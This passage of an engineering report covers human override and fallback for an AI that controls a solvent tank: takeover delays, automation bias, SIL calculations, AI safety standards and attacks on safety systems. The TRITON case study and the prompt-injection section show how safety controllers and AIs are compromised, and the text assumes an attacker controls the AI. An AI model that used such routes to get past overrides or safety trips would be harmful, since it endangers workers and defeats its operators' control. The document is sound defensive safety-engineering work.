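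A person may also need time to gain control after taking over. In a simulator study by Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014), *Transition to manual*, drivers took around 35 to 40 seconds after the handover to steady their steering. On the tank, an operator who has turned the switch may likewise need time to learn how far each button press moves the valve.

A person who watches attentively may still not understand that they need to act. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) had 76 people supervise a highly reliable automated car on a test track for about half an hour. The car then failed to react to a stationary object in its lane. Twenty-one people hit the object because they expected the car to deal with it, even though they had seen it in time. This result is worrying because reminders to watch the road and keep hands on the wheel would not have fixed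 the problem.

Plant operators often have to judge an automated system's recommendation. *Automation bias* is the tendency to follow automated advice instead of checking for oneself. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave 80 students a simulated flying task with accurate instruments, and gave half of them an automated aid as well. Students with the aid missed 41 percent of the events it failed to mention, compared with 3 percent for students who had only the instruments. When the aid recommended something that the instruments contradicted, students followed it about 65 percent of the time.

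Experts do better, but not well enough to be relied on. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to classify, along with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
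| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Newer AI systems and training users in their weaknesses have not removed automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor received six written cases and optional advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73 percent on average, compared with 85 percent for the others.

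Doctors reading written cases are in a different position from operators watching a tank. The doctors had 75 minutes and no alarms, which should have made checking easier than in a control room, but they had no instruments to check the AI against. An operator has a level gauge, but it helps only if the operator looks at it before accepting the recommendation. Having accurate instruments was not enough for Skitka's students. The request for a refill at full flow should therefore show the tank's level and outflow first and the AI's reasons afterwards. Some AI errors leave no visible sign. Adelard gives the example of an output that is wrong but highly plausible, which even a vigilant operator can't catch without separate information to compare it with.

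### What simulators can and cannot settle

Simulator results are most trustworthy as comparisons. If people respond faster to a sound than to a light in a simulator, they probably do in a control room too. The absolute times are more doubtful, and most of the reasons for doubt suggest that they are too short. Participants know that they are in an experiment and suspect that something will go wrong. They have usually been watching for less than two hours, whereas operators may have been watching for months. Zhang and colleagues found that people who had already met one takeover in an experiment were faster at the next, so averages over repeated trials make people look quicker than they would be the first time.

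Other differences can make people slower in a simulator than in real operation. A participant may brake late because a simulated crash hurts nobody, and student participants lack an operator's training. Testing the plant's own crews in a full copy of its control room avoids the second problem, but the crews still know they are in a simulator. On balance, a designer should treat a good simulator time as the minimum a real operator will need. There is little reason to expect people who fail in the simulator to succeed in the plant.

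### The death in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's automated driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber employee sat behind the wheel to take over if the software made a mistake. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

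| Time before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 s | The car's sensors detect Herzberg, but the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.6 to 1.2 s | The software changes the classification several times and never identifies a pedestrian |
| About 1 s | The operator looks back at the road |
| 1.2 to 0.2 s | The software recognises the danger but holds back braking for one second, in case of a false alarm |
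| 0.2 s | The car sounds an alert and begins to slow down |
| 0.02 s | The operator turns the steering wheel |

The operator braked only after the impact. She had been looking at her phone for much of the journey, and the NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It thought an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe.

But the design did nothing to shorten any part of the operator's delay. With an alert 5.6 seconds before impact, the average driver in the takeover studies would have had about three seconds left to brake or steer. An alert 0.2 seconds before impact is too late for anyone to use. Uber had also switched off the car's factory emergency braking while its own software was driving, and had designed that software to leave some emergencies to the operator. The operator was therefore the last protection against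 the failures that the software could not detect.

Uber weakened that protection further when it cut the crew of its test cars from two people to one a few months before the crash. Cameras recorded the operators, but managers seldom reviewed the recordings, so nobody corrected a habit that the recordings showed. The NTSB listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and ineffective supervision of operators among the contributing causes. These seem to deserve great weight, because experiments since the 1940s had shown that people watch poorly when little happens. A company that relies on someone to watch for hours has to plan for lapses of attention.

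### Losing the skill to run things by hand

An operator who notices the problem, understands it and takes over in time still has to be able to control the tank. People lose skills they rarely practise, some parts faster than others. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots still scanned the instruments and handled the controls fairly well. They had more trouble with mental tasks such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without the navigation display, deciding the next step and recognising an instrument failure. An operator taking over from an AI needs those same mental skills.

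The first evidence of such an effect with modern AI comes from hospitals. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four centres in Poland that introduced an AI to point out growths in the bowel. It looked only at examinations done without the AI. Doctors found at least one growth of the relevant type in 28.4 percent of 795 patients before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4 percent of 648 patients afterwards.

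The study compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random, so a change in the patients or the workload could explain part of the fall. If the effect is real, it appeared within months. The doctors were experienced, and the effect could be larger for people who learn the job with AI from the start. At Yokkaichi, anyone who joined the control room after the AI took over the two valves may never have adjusted them by hand for a whole shift.

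### Norsk Hydro in 2019

Sustained manual operation also takes people, paper and time. On 19 March 2019, the aluminium producer Norsk Hydro discovered ransomware, which encrypts files so that criminals can demand payment, spreading through its network. The company refused to pay, isolated its plants and switched many of them to manual operation. No AI was involved, but an owner who had to turn off an AI at many sites at once would face much the same task.

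How well manual operation worked depended on the type of plant. Hydro's power stations ran normally, and its smelters kept producing with more manual work than usual. The division that shapes aluminium into customers' products had much more trouble because its plants depended on computers for orders and production data. According to the company's updates, most of that division was back to 70 or 80 percent of its normal output a week after the attack, but the unit that makes parts for buildings was still almost at a standstill. Hydro put the cost of the first full week at 300 to 350 million Norwegian kroner, then about 35 to 40 million US dollars.

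The BBC's *How a ransomware attack cost one firm £45m* (2019) reports that workers fell back on pen and paper, and that in some places retired employees came in to help because they remembered how to run the lines the old way. A designer cannot rely on this kind of recovery, because those retired workers had learnt the job before the computers arrived, and there will be fewer of them each year.

Running one valve on one tank by hand means little more than adjusting the inflow and reading the gauge. At Yokkaichi, returning to the old routine of one adjustment every 15 minutes would add 96 adjustments a day to the operators' other work. An owner whose fallback is manual operation should therefore state how many people it needs on each shift and how many days they can keep it up. The instructions for manual operation have to be on paper. If the plant cannot find enough people, manual operation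 is a safe state only for a limited time, and an orderly shutdown has to follow.

### Counting a supervisor as protection

*Benchmarking Industry Practices for the Use of Alarms As Safeguards* (2013) reports that some companies counted no risk reduction from an operator's response, while others assumed that it reduced a risk by a factor of 100.

There are good reasons to give operators credit. People notice things that no sensor measures. Bridges and colleagues value operators because they can recognise a false alarm and avoid an unnecessary shutdown, which an automatic trip cannot do. They also point out that instruments fail. The drills at the three chemical companies suggest that trained operators are dependable when they have a clear alarm, a known response and at least 10 minutes. A rule that gave such operators no credit would push owners to add automatic trips, which would bring spurious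 trips.

But a person supervising an AI usually lacks the conditions that made those operators succeed. The fault may be new, the AI may supply the information the operator needs to judge it, and months may pass between real problems. The supervisor is often not independent either, an objection investigators also raised after Buncefield. Bridges and colleagues would give an operator no credit for correcting a situation that the operator's own mistake had started. By the same reasoning, someone who has just approved a bad command from the AI cannot also count as the person who will notice that it was bad.

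The objections are strong enough that general supervision should get no credit, though a specific response to a specific alarm can get some. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* treats such a response as a chain from the sensor and the alarm through the operator to the valve, and every link has to work. If the alarm relies on the same gauge as the AI, a failure of that gauge makes both fail.

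For the tank, the designer should not count the operator as a safeguard against the fast overflow, since nobody can depend on a person to act within 20 seconds. The designer could reasonably count the operator as a safeguard against the slow drift, given 13 minutes 20 seconds to respond, an alarm from an independent sensor and a one-line instruction to take the valve to manual and close it. Bridges and colleagues would still ask for a calculation or timed drills first, because the operator has less than 15 minutes.

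## Calculating the risk and meeting functional safety standards

Nobody can count on an operator to stop the solvent tank's fast overflow, so the PID controller and the separate safety trip have to stop it between them. How reliable they need to be depends on how often the AI starts such an overflow and how often the owner will accept one that isn't stopped.

### Safety integrity levels

The tank's trip at 3.8 m may not be needed for years, and a fault in it can go unnoticed all that time. Engineers therefore rate such a function by its *probability of failure on demand*, the chance that it fails when needed. IEC 61508, the general functional safety standard that IEC 61511 builds on, sorts these probabilities into four safety integrity levels (SILs).

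| Level | Average probability of failure on demand | Factor by which it reduces the risk |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

These bands apply to functions that the plant needs no more than once a year. For functions in more frequent or continuous use, the measure is dangerous failures per hour. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), a draft of the third edition, sets lower limits of a 0.00001 probability of dangerous failure on demand and one dangerous failure in a billion hours for any single safety system. IEC considers these the best that relatively complex equipment can achieve at present.

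A safety integrity level (SIL) describes the whole function, from sensor to valve. Connecting a SIL 3 sensor to a valve that often jams does not make the function SIL 3. A higher level is not always better. The *Technical Guide* (2025) from BSI, Britain's national standards body, points out that excessive protection can cost too much and restrict how the plant runs.

The probabilities cover parts that wear out or break at random, but not *systematic failures*, which come from a mistake in the design or procedures and recur until someone corrects it. A trip mistakenly set at 4.1 m will never prevent an overflow, however good its parts are. According to IEC's draft, such failures generally cannot be quantified. The standard instead prescribes methods of design, review and testing, and lets the designer claim the target probability only after meeting all the requirements.

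### The tank's layers of protection

*Layer of protection analysis* shows how reliable the trip must be. The analyst takes one cause and one outcome, estimates how often the cause occurs each year, and multiplies that frequency by the chance that each layer of protection fails. A layer counts only if it could prevent the outcome alone, neither the cause nor the failure of another layer disables it, and someone can test it.

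Suppose the AI sends a dangerous command while the outflow is stopped 0.5 times a year, or once every two years. The PID controller fails to stop the rise one time in ten. The owner will accept one overflow in 10,000 years, or 0.0001 a year. The calculation is then:

overflows a year = 0.5 × 0.1 × the trip's probability of failure on demand

To meet the target, the trip may fail on at most 1 in 500 demands (0.002), which is SIL 2. The specification should state this number as well as the level, because a trip that failed on 0.009 of demands would also be SIL 2 but would miss the target, with the tank overflowing about once in 2,200 years.

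The operator can't react in time, so the analysis can't justify counting the operator as another layer that fails one time in ten. With that credit, the trip could fail 2% of the time, and a cheaper SIL 1 design would seem to be enough. If the operator prevents none of these overflows, the tank with the cheaper trip overflows once in 1,000 years, ten times as often as the owner intended.

### How often the AI causes trouble

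The AI's rate of 0.5 dangerous commands a year is the least certain number in this calculation. Industry databases list failure rates for valves and sensors, but they can't list one for a model that a plant has trained on its own data.

IEC 61508 allows an owner to treat an ordinary control system as separate from the safety system if the two are independent and the analysis covers every reasonably foreseeable dangerous failure of the control system. The owner must also support the claimed failure rate with operating experience, a recognised analysis or industry data. Even with strong evidence, the owner can't claim a rate lower than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, or about 0.088 a year.

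Operating experience accumulates slowly. After *n* years without a dangerous command, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *n* per year, at 95 percent confidence. The table shows what this limit means for the tank's trip.

| Years without a dangerous command | Highest plausible rate | Trip may fail at most | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 a year | 0.00033 of the time | SIL 3 |
| 4 | 0.75 a year | 0.0013 | SIL 2 |
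| 6 | 0.5 a year | 0.002 | SIL 2 |
| 34 | 0.088 a year | 0.011 | SIL 1 |

The four uneventful years at Yokkaichi would on their own support only a claim that the AI issues no more than about 0.75 dangerous commands a year. An owner can start gathering evidence earlier, while the AI only gives advice, because a dangerous recommendation counts as a dangerous command even if the operator rejects it. Simulated runs also provide evidence, to the extent that the simulator is realistic. Retraining the AI weakens all this evidence because the evidence came from the previous model, which no longer controls the valve.

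It is safer to design the trip for an AI that performs worse than expected, because overestimating the AI could go unnoticed until the tank overflows. If the owner underestimates it, they spend somewhat too much on testing.

### How often to test the trip

Suppose the trip's sensor, logic and valve together have 4 dangerous undetected failures in 10 million hours. "Undetected" means that the equipment doesn't report the fault itself, so it stays hidden until a test or a real demand. A fault is equally likely to begin at any point between two tests, so on average it has been present for half the interval when the test reveals it. This gives an approximate formula:

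average probability of failure on demand = failure rate × test interval ÷ 2

With yearly tests, 8,760 hours apart, the result is 0.0000004 × 8,760 ÷ 2, or about 0.00175, which is within the limit of 0.002. Testing every two years doubles it to about 0.0035, so the trip exceeds the limit even though it is still SIL 2 and none of its parts have changed. The longest acceptable interval is 10,000 hours, just under 14 months, so a yearly test can run about seven weeks late.

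The formula assumes that each test finds every fault. Suppose the yearly test sends a false high-level signal and checks that the valve shuts, but doesn't check whether the sensor can detect real solvent. If the test misses a tenth of dangerous faults, and these remain until an overhaul every ten years, the average probability of failure rises to about 0.0033. Testing can also reduce protection while it is under way. Even if the test finds every fault, disabling the trip for eight hours a year while the AI is running the tank adds 0.0009, for a total of about 0.0027. Technicians can avoid this added risk by shutting off the solvent supply by hand before the test, so that the tank can't overflow while the trip is disabled.

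More frequent tests could compensate for limited experience with a new AI. Testing every two months would reduce the probability to about 0.0003, low enough for an AI with only one uneventful year of operation. It would not by itself make the trip SIL 3, because IEC 61511 also normally requires a SIL 3 function to keep working after one part has failed, which a single valve can't do.

The failure rate also needs scrutiny. Ten million hours is about 1,140 years, so the data must come from many sites, where the solvent, weather and maintenance may differ. If the 4 failures are an actual count, the true rate could statistically be as high as 10 per ten million hours, and the trip would then need testing about every five and a half months. BSI warns against relying too heavily on generic failure-rate tables for complex digital systems. The tables are more reasonable for a float switch and a spring-loaded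 valve, which is a good reason to use such simple parts in the trip.

### When one fault defeats both layers

Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the layers fail independently. Suppose, to save money, the designer connects the PID controller and the trip to the same level sensor, which fails on 1 percent of demands. When it fails, neither layer reacts, so the tank overflows:

0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005 times a year

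That is once in 200 years, or 50 times the target rate. A better valve or a second PID controller would make no difference. Buying a second sensor is much easier than getting the shared sensor to fail at most 0.0002 of the time, which the target would require even if everything else were perfect.

Much smaller overlaps can also matter. Suppose the layers have separate sensors, but 5 percent of the trip's failures have a cause that also disables the PID controller. Perhaps both depend on one power supply, or the same technician calibrates both sensors against a faulty gauge. The chance that both layers fail is then:

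0.05 × 0.00175 + 0.95 × 0.00175 × 0.1 = about 0.00025

The tank overflows about once in 7,900 years. This rate misses the target, even though 95 percent of the trip's failures are unrelated to the PID controller.

The cause of the problem can disable a layer too. A stuck gauge misleads the PID controller as well as the AI, so the analysis needs a separate calculation for that fault. If a stuck gauge leads to an unnoticed rise once in 20 years, and only the trip can stop it, the totals are:

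| Cause | Times a year | PID controller fails | Trip fails | Overflows a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous command from the AI | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.00175 | 0.0000875 |
| Stuck gauge | 0.05 | 1 | 0.00175 | 0.0000875 |
| Total | | | | 0.000175 |

Either cause alone would meet the target, but together they exceed it by 75 percent. Testing the trip every six months would bring the total back under the target, to 0.0000875. Giving the PID controller its own gauge would also help, and might be cheaper over the life of the tank.

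A second complete trip would help less than its own reliability suggests, because some failures, called common-cause failures, would disable both trips. If the two trips failed independently and technicians tested both yearly, both would be out of action only about 0.000004 of the time. If 5 percent of failures affected both, this would rise to about 0.00009, more than 20 times higher. The two trips should therefore use different kinds of sensor, and different people should maintain them. The new edition of IEC 61508 gives common-cause failures more attention, and IEC lists requirements on them among the changes to the part on hardware.

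### What ordinary control layers can earn

An AI often has several safeguards inside the control system. The tank has software limits on commands, a monitor for unfamiliar inputs and a PID controller as fallback. Suppose each of these safeguards, and the operator, fails one time in ten. The four probabilities multiply to 0.0001, which gives 0.5 × 0.0001 = 0.00005 overflows a year. On paper, the tank would overflow once in 20,000 years, half as often as the target allows, even without a safety trip.

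IEC 61511 rules out this kind of calculation. Its first part, published in 2016 and amended in 2017, remains in the current set (IEC, 2026). A layer in the ordinary control system can count for a risk reduction of at most a factor of ten, unless the owner builds it to the same standard as a safety function. Only one such layer counts if the control system itself causes the problem. Two can count if the cause lies elsewhere and the layers are independent of each other and of that cause.

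Because the AI is part of the control system, the owner can take credit for only one of the three technical safeguards, and none for the operator. Without a trip, the tank would therefore overflow once in 20 years, not once in 20,000. The single factor of ten should go to the PID controller, because it is the most predictable and the easiest to test. The command limits and the monitor should still reduce how often the AI causes trouble, but the owner has to show that reduction in the AI's own record.

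The standard allows the owner to claim more than a tenfold risk reduction for a well-built fallback, but the owner would then have to design, document and test the controller, its sensor and its valve as a safety function. A record of few failures would not be enough, because two layers in one control system often share networks, power supplies and staff.

The rules on sharing also apply to individual devices. IEC 61511 prohibits using one device for both ordinary control and a safety function if its failure would both create the danger and disable the protection, unless an analysis shows the overall risk is acceptable. With a shared level sensor, the tank's risk is 50 times the acceptable level.

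IEC 61508 also expects the people who check the work to be independent. An engineer who has spent a year designing the tank's trip is poorly placed to notice what the analysis left out. Changes in the third edition include new requirements on how independent the checkers must be and more detailed ones on competence (IEC, 2026).

### Classifying the AI

*Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (ISO/IEC TR 5469, 2024) describes how AI fits into this framework. It classifies an AI by its use and by how well existing methods can assure it. The usage levels run from A, where the AI is inside a safety system, to D, where it can't affect safety functions.

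| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example on the tank |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Makes decisions within a safety function | Recognises a high level on camera and shuts the safety valve |
| A2 | Works within the safety system without making its decisions | Looks for signs of wear in the safety valve |
| B1 and B2 | Helps engineers develop the safety function | Writes the trip's program |
| C | Is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | Sets the inlet valve, which affects how often the tank needs the trip |
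| D | Is outside the safety function and separate enough not to affect it | Forecasts next month's solvent orders |

Levels A and B each have two grades, depending on whether the AI's work can lead to automated decisions in the finished function. The tank's AI belongs to level C. Calling it level D because the trip has its own sensor and valve would hide the 0.5 dangerous commands a year from which the calculation starts.

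The second part of the classification is the technology. Engineers can develop and check a Class I technology using existing functional safety standards. A Class II technology doesn't fully meet those standards, but additional methods can show that the risk is low enough. For Class III, nobody has yet identified enough methods to show this. A small decision tree that an engineer can read line by line might be Class I, while a large neural network is probably Class II at best. A technology's class can change as methods improve, even if the AI stays the same.

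For technologies that don't meet existing standards directly, ISO/IEC divide the work into three stages: collecting data, deriving a model from the data and human knowledge, and using the model to produce outputs. At each stage, the developer states which properties matter and what evidence is acceptable. For the tank's AI, the developer could require first-stage data from runs in which the outflow stopped at many different levels. At a later stage, the developer could require the model to react to each stop within a fixed time.

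The final ISO/IEC draft also explains that models that keep learning after installation are especially hard to assure because their behaviour gradually moves away from what the engineers tested. A frozen model that engineers occasionally replace after new tests is therefore easier to assure than one that adjusts itself every night.

TR 5469 gives advice but sets no requirements for an owner to comply with. *No safe AI standardization in sight at present*, a conference paper by Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues (2025), criticizes it.

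### Controllability

ISO/IEC TS 8200, also from 2024, covers whether a person or another system can intervene in what an AI is doing. According to Sharma and Pursiainen, it emphasises observability, transfer of control, reaction to uncertainty and verification that the AI is controllable. They conclude that more autonomy is acceptable in critical infrastructure only if people can monitor the system, interrupt it and take over in time.

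On the tank, the operator's display provides observability and the selector transfers control. If the selector has moved but the valve's position sensor has not confirmed the change, there is uncertainty about who has control, so the design has to specify what the valve does meanwhile. Verification means turning the switch under realistic conditions and measuring the result. These requirements are sensible but don't amount to a risk reduction, because even a tank with an excellent selector can overflow if no one reaches it in time. Evidence of controllability therefore can't replace the layer of protection analysis.

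### Standards still in preparation

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 was still current in November 2026. Voting on the final drafts of the third edition's general, hardware and software parts closed on 13 November, according to IEC. The 61508 Association expects the new edition in early 2027 (*Standards Development*).

The 2025 draft is the first to specify which kinds of AI the standard covers. It applies to Class I algorithms directly and to Class II algorithms in combination with a separate document, ISO/IEC TS 22440. It provides no way to apply the standard to Class III algorithms, but it allows the hardware that runs them to have a safety integrity level (SIL). A supplier could therefore truthfully advertise a SIL 2 computer running a neural network that has no SIL. Buyers should ask whether the certificate covers the hardware or the neural network.

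The software part has changed too. IEC (2026) mentions new requirements for regression testing, which checks that a change has not broken something that used to work, and separate guidance on data-driven systems. Regression tests are useful after retraining, but they cover only situations that someone has already thought to test.

TS 22440 is meant to turn the advice in TR 5469 into requirements. BSI explains that existing general standards do not fully address AI in safety-critical systems, which makes it hard for industries to adopt the technology. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a project notice from the German standards body DIN, the first part will contain requirements for AI inside safety functions, conventional safety functions around an AI, and AI as a design tool. ISO/IEC records show that the third part, which contains examples, was still a committee draft when its comment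 period closed on 11 April 2026.

If the new IEC 61508 comes out before TS 22440 is complete, it will refer designers to requirements for Class II that they can't yet apply. The tank's owner can avoid this problem by keeping AI out of the trip, since existing standards cover a conventional safety function around an AI-controlled plant.

### Whether AI should perform a safety function

Some engineers think that refusing to use AI in safety functions may become hard to defend. Michael Kindermann, head of functional safety at the sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs, discusses this in *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI* (2025), a post to a safety engineers' mailing list. He writes that anyone who used AI in a safety function today would have to explain why they took the risk, but that one day they might have to explain why they did not use an AI that would have prevented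 an accident. He adds that some people think this day has already come for applications with simpler inputs than a self-driving car's.

The case for AI is strongest where conventional equipment can't do the job. A float switch can detect a high level, but it can't recognise a person lying beside the tank or a thin jet of solvent from a pipe joint. Even an imperfect camera system could save lives in such cases. SIL 1 is not very demanding, since it allows a function to fail up to one time in ten. About 30 consecutive successful tests would support that figure with 95 percent confidence, compared with about 1,500 for the tank's limit of 0.002.

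The main weakness of the argument is that these test counts are valid only if the tests resemble the real demands. A valve that sticks at random might work on the next attempt, but a neural network that misreads a certain image will normally misread it again. Its errors are therefore systematic failures, and 1,500 similar tests provide little evidence about how it will handle a different kind of image. A safety function has to work in extreme but critical cases, but ISO/IEC warn that training tends to favour common cases and may overlook these.

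The National Academies say that learned vision systems will never be perfect and that formal proofs do not scale to large networks, so engineers have to rely on testing. Training data also leave the specification incomplete, because nobody can collect an example of every possible input. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), from the Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET), notes that the methods used to build AI differ greatly from those that conventional safety standards recommend. Designers therefore need a different safety argument, and the IET recommends caution where the consequences could be severe.

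*Taming Silent Failures* (2025) suggests that an AI responsible for a function at ASIL D, the highest safety level for cars, could be paired with a simpler monitor verified to the lower ASIL B and a verified safe state. This seems too lenient. The car standard, ISO 26262, lets designers split an ASIL D requirement into two ASIL B parts, but both parts must then meet that level. If nobody can verify the AI, the monitor has to meet the full ASIL D requirement itself.

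A better compromise is to let the AI add protection without replacing existing protection. On the tank, a camera system could shut the safety valve when it detects a leak, but it could not hold the valve open or delay the conventional trip. Its worst failures would be spurious trips and missed leaks that no other safeguard would have caught. The owner would claim no risk reduction for it, so the risk calculation would not depend on whether the AI works.

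Evidence from real demands would build up too slowly to change that arrangement for a level trip. At one demand every 20 years, 30 demands would take 600 years, and a float switch already does the job well. Cars are a more promising case because no simple sensor can recognise a pedestrian and a large fleet meets many pedestrians every day. But the fleet's software changes often, and after each change its owner has to show how much of the earlier evidence still applies.

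## Protecting the override and the fallback from attack

The risk calculation for the solvent tank treats failures as accidents that rarely coincide, but an attacker can cause them all at once. Someone who controlled the AI, the PID controller and the safety trip could overflow the tank at any time, despite the trip's low probability of failure on demand.

### What an attacker could want

An attacker might want to cause a spill, or only to stop the plant. Either way, the override and the fallback are natural targets.

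| Aim | Effect on the tank | Main defence |
|---|---|---|
| Block the override | The operator turns the switch, but the AI keeps control of the valve | Direct wiring from the switch and the red button, with no network in between |
| Disable the safety system | The safety valve stays open at 3.8 m | Trip logic that nobody can change over a network |
| Feed false readings to the monitor | The gauge shows 2.0 m while the tank fills | A separate sensor wired directly to the trip |
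| Force needless shutdowns | The safety valve keeps closing and the downstream process stops | Milder responses to doubtful signals, and a limit on remote stops |

The override's signal path avoids the AI's computer, so blocking it would take physical access to the panel or the wiring, which locks and doors protect better than software does. It may be easier to deceive the operator, who won't press a button if the screen shows normal tank readings. Too many alarms can also keep the operator from acting. BSI notes that an attack causing shutdowns also sets off many high-priority alarms, which can hide the few that point to an intruder. It recommends separating safety and security alarms from routine ones.

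### TRITON

In 2017, attackers installed malware, now known as TRITON, on the Triconex controllers in the safety instrumented system of Petro Rabigh, a refining and petrochemical company in Saudi Arabia. Schneider Electric had made the controllers to shut the plant down safely in an emergency. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns*, the malware was designed to let the plant run unsafely while appearing to run normally. An American indictment accuses an employee of a Russian defence ministry institute of taking part in the attack. No court has tested these allegations.

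The attackers revealed themselves by accident. Idaho National Laboratory's *Case Study* (2022), which draws on public reports, says that the malware shut down one safety controller on 2 June, stopping the refinery for seven days. Engineers blamed a mechanical fault. On 4 August, six controllers started a safety shutdown, and the refinery stopped for another ten days. The controllers' redundant processors compare their program code, and this time the comparison failed. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) attributes the anomaly to bugs in the malware.

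The controllers responded as a safety system should when it detects an internal fault. But this is weak evidence that such a system can withstand an attack, because the attackers' mistakes saved the plant. The FBI says the malware gave them complete remote control of the safety system. Better-written malware might have stayed hidden until the plant needed an emergency shutdown and the safety system failed to carry it out. Julian Gutmanis, who helped investigate the attack, said the worst case was a release of toxic hydrogen sulfide, according to Dark Reading's *Triton/Trisis Attack Was More Widespread Than Publicly Known* (2019).

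Petro Rabigh had nominally separated its office and control networks, but Gutmanis found that the buffer zone between them was badly configured and that the attackers had passed through it. Each controller also had a second protection, a physical key switch. ICS-CERT's *Schneider Electric Triconex Tricon (Update B)* (2018) explains that the malware could take effect only if this switch was in the "PROGRAM" position. According to the podcast Darknet Diaries, someone had left six controllers in that position, perhaps to avoid the ten-minute walk from the control room. This account is second-hand but plausible, since staff will soon start skipping a step that takes ten minutes each time unless someone checks the switches.

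The companies disagree about why nobody recognised the June shutdown as an attack. Gutmanis said that Schneider Electric's investigation was insufficient. Schneider Electric replied that its customer had removed the processors and sent them to a laboratory in California, and that the processors had lost their memory when disconnected from power. Settling on a fault too early gave the attackers at Petro Rabigh two more months. BSI recommends that investigators consider a fault, a failure and an attack in parallel until they have established the cause.

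According to the FBI, the attackers got back into a file server after the August shutdown to learn how the plant had responded. An owner should therefore keep emergency plans and investigation notes off the network under investigation. Miller, Brubaker and colleagues reported that the same attacker had entered a second critical facility (*TRITON Actor TTP Profile, Custom Attack Tools, Detections, and ATT&CK Mapping*, 2019).

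### Separation and write protection

The FBI recommends an isolated network for safety systems and a one-way gateway for any application that needs their data. A one-way gateway lets data out but has no return path. On the tank, the AI could then read the trip's level sensor without being able to send the trip a command.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre prefers a similar arrangement for AI in general, in which the plant pushes data out and the AI has no standing access to the plant's network. This is enough for an AI that only informs or advises. The tank's AI also has to send commands to the inlet valve, so the designer should restrict the return path as much as possible, for example to one number, the requested valve position, sent to the software that enforces the limits. That software should reject anything else, including new programs and changes to the limits.

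A one-way gateway prevents the supplier from repairing the safety system remotely, and it also blocks remote stop commands. If the owner wants a remote stop, it needs its own channel that can carry only that command.

The tank's trip can avoid the problem that TRITON exploited by having no program to rewrite. A float switch breaks a circuit, and a spring shuts the valve. A refinery with hundreds of trips needs programmable controllers, which need write protection. The FBI and ICS-CERT recommend an alarm on the operators' screens whenever a key switch is in the "PROGRAM" position, and the FBI also recommends regular audits of the keys.

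Write protection can't replace isolation. *Ethernet Vulnerabilities in Safety Instrumented Systems (SIS)*, by the industrial security company Dragos, describes flaws in the module that connects Triconex controllers to a network. An attacker can exploit these flaws even with the key in the "Run" position.

Someone can also break the isolation by accident. In an example from BSI, a technician plugs in a wireless adapter for an update, gets called away and forgets it. A network diagram is therefore poor evidence of isolation. Someone should test the isolation by trying to reach the safety network from the AI's computer, and repeat the test after every change to either one.

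### When someone else controls the AI

*Prompt injection* means hiding instructions in material that an AI reads, such as a web page or a maintenance report. The Australian Cyber Security Centre lists it among the security risks specific to AI. The AI that sets the tank's inlet valve reads only numbers, so it isn't vulnerable to prompt injection, although false numbers can still make it set the valve wrongly. An LLM assistant that reads suppliers' manuals and shift notes is more vulnerable, because anyone who can edit those documents may be able to influence what it does.

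Training a model to ignore such instructions may help, but the plant's safety should not depend on it. The designer should assume that an attacker has complete control of the AI and work out what the remaining rules would let the attacker do.

An attacker could use the AI to shut the tank's inlet, since the rules permit any reduction in inflow. With the outflow running, the level would drop from 2.0 m to 0.59 m in about 14 minutes, and the PID controller would then take over. The attacker could also have the AI hold the inflow at its cap of 1.5 cubic metres a minute, which would raise the level to 3.4 m after 28 minutes and again trigger a PID takeover. After a second takeover within a day, the AI stays off until engineers have reviewed it. The attacker could therefore disturb the tank twice, but would need to defeat other protections to cause a spill or damage the downstream process.

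The attacker could also make the AI request a refill at full flow, with a convincing false explanation. The operator can catch this only if the approval screen shows a level reading that doesn't come from the AI. It is safer still to separate the assistant that reads documents from the AI that sends commands and block all text between them.

The AI also needs its own account. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends that logs identify the AI separately from people and ordinary machines. If the tank's AI used an operator's account, its commands would be logged as the operator's. Any rule that stops an AI from undoing a person's recent changes would also fail, because the software couldn't distinguish the AI's changes from the operator's. The account should allow the AI to request a valve position but not to change the limits, move the selector, silence alarms or edit the log. A separate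 account also lets staff cut off the AI without locking out the operator.

### False readings

An attacker who falsifies level sensor readings can hide a real danger or signal a false one. How many sensors this takes depends on how the trip combines their readings.

| Arrangement | Sensors to falsify to hide a high level | Sensors to falsify to force a trip |
|---|---|---|
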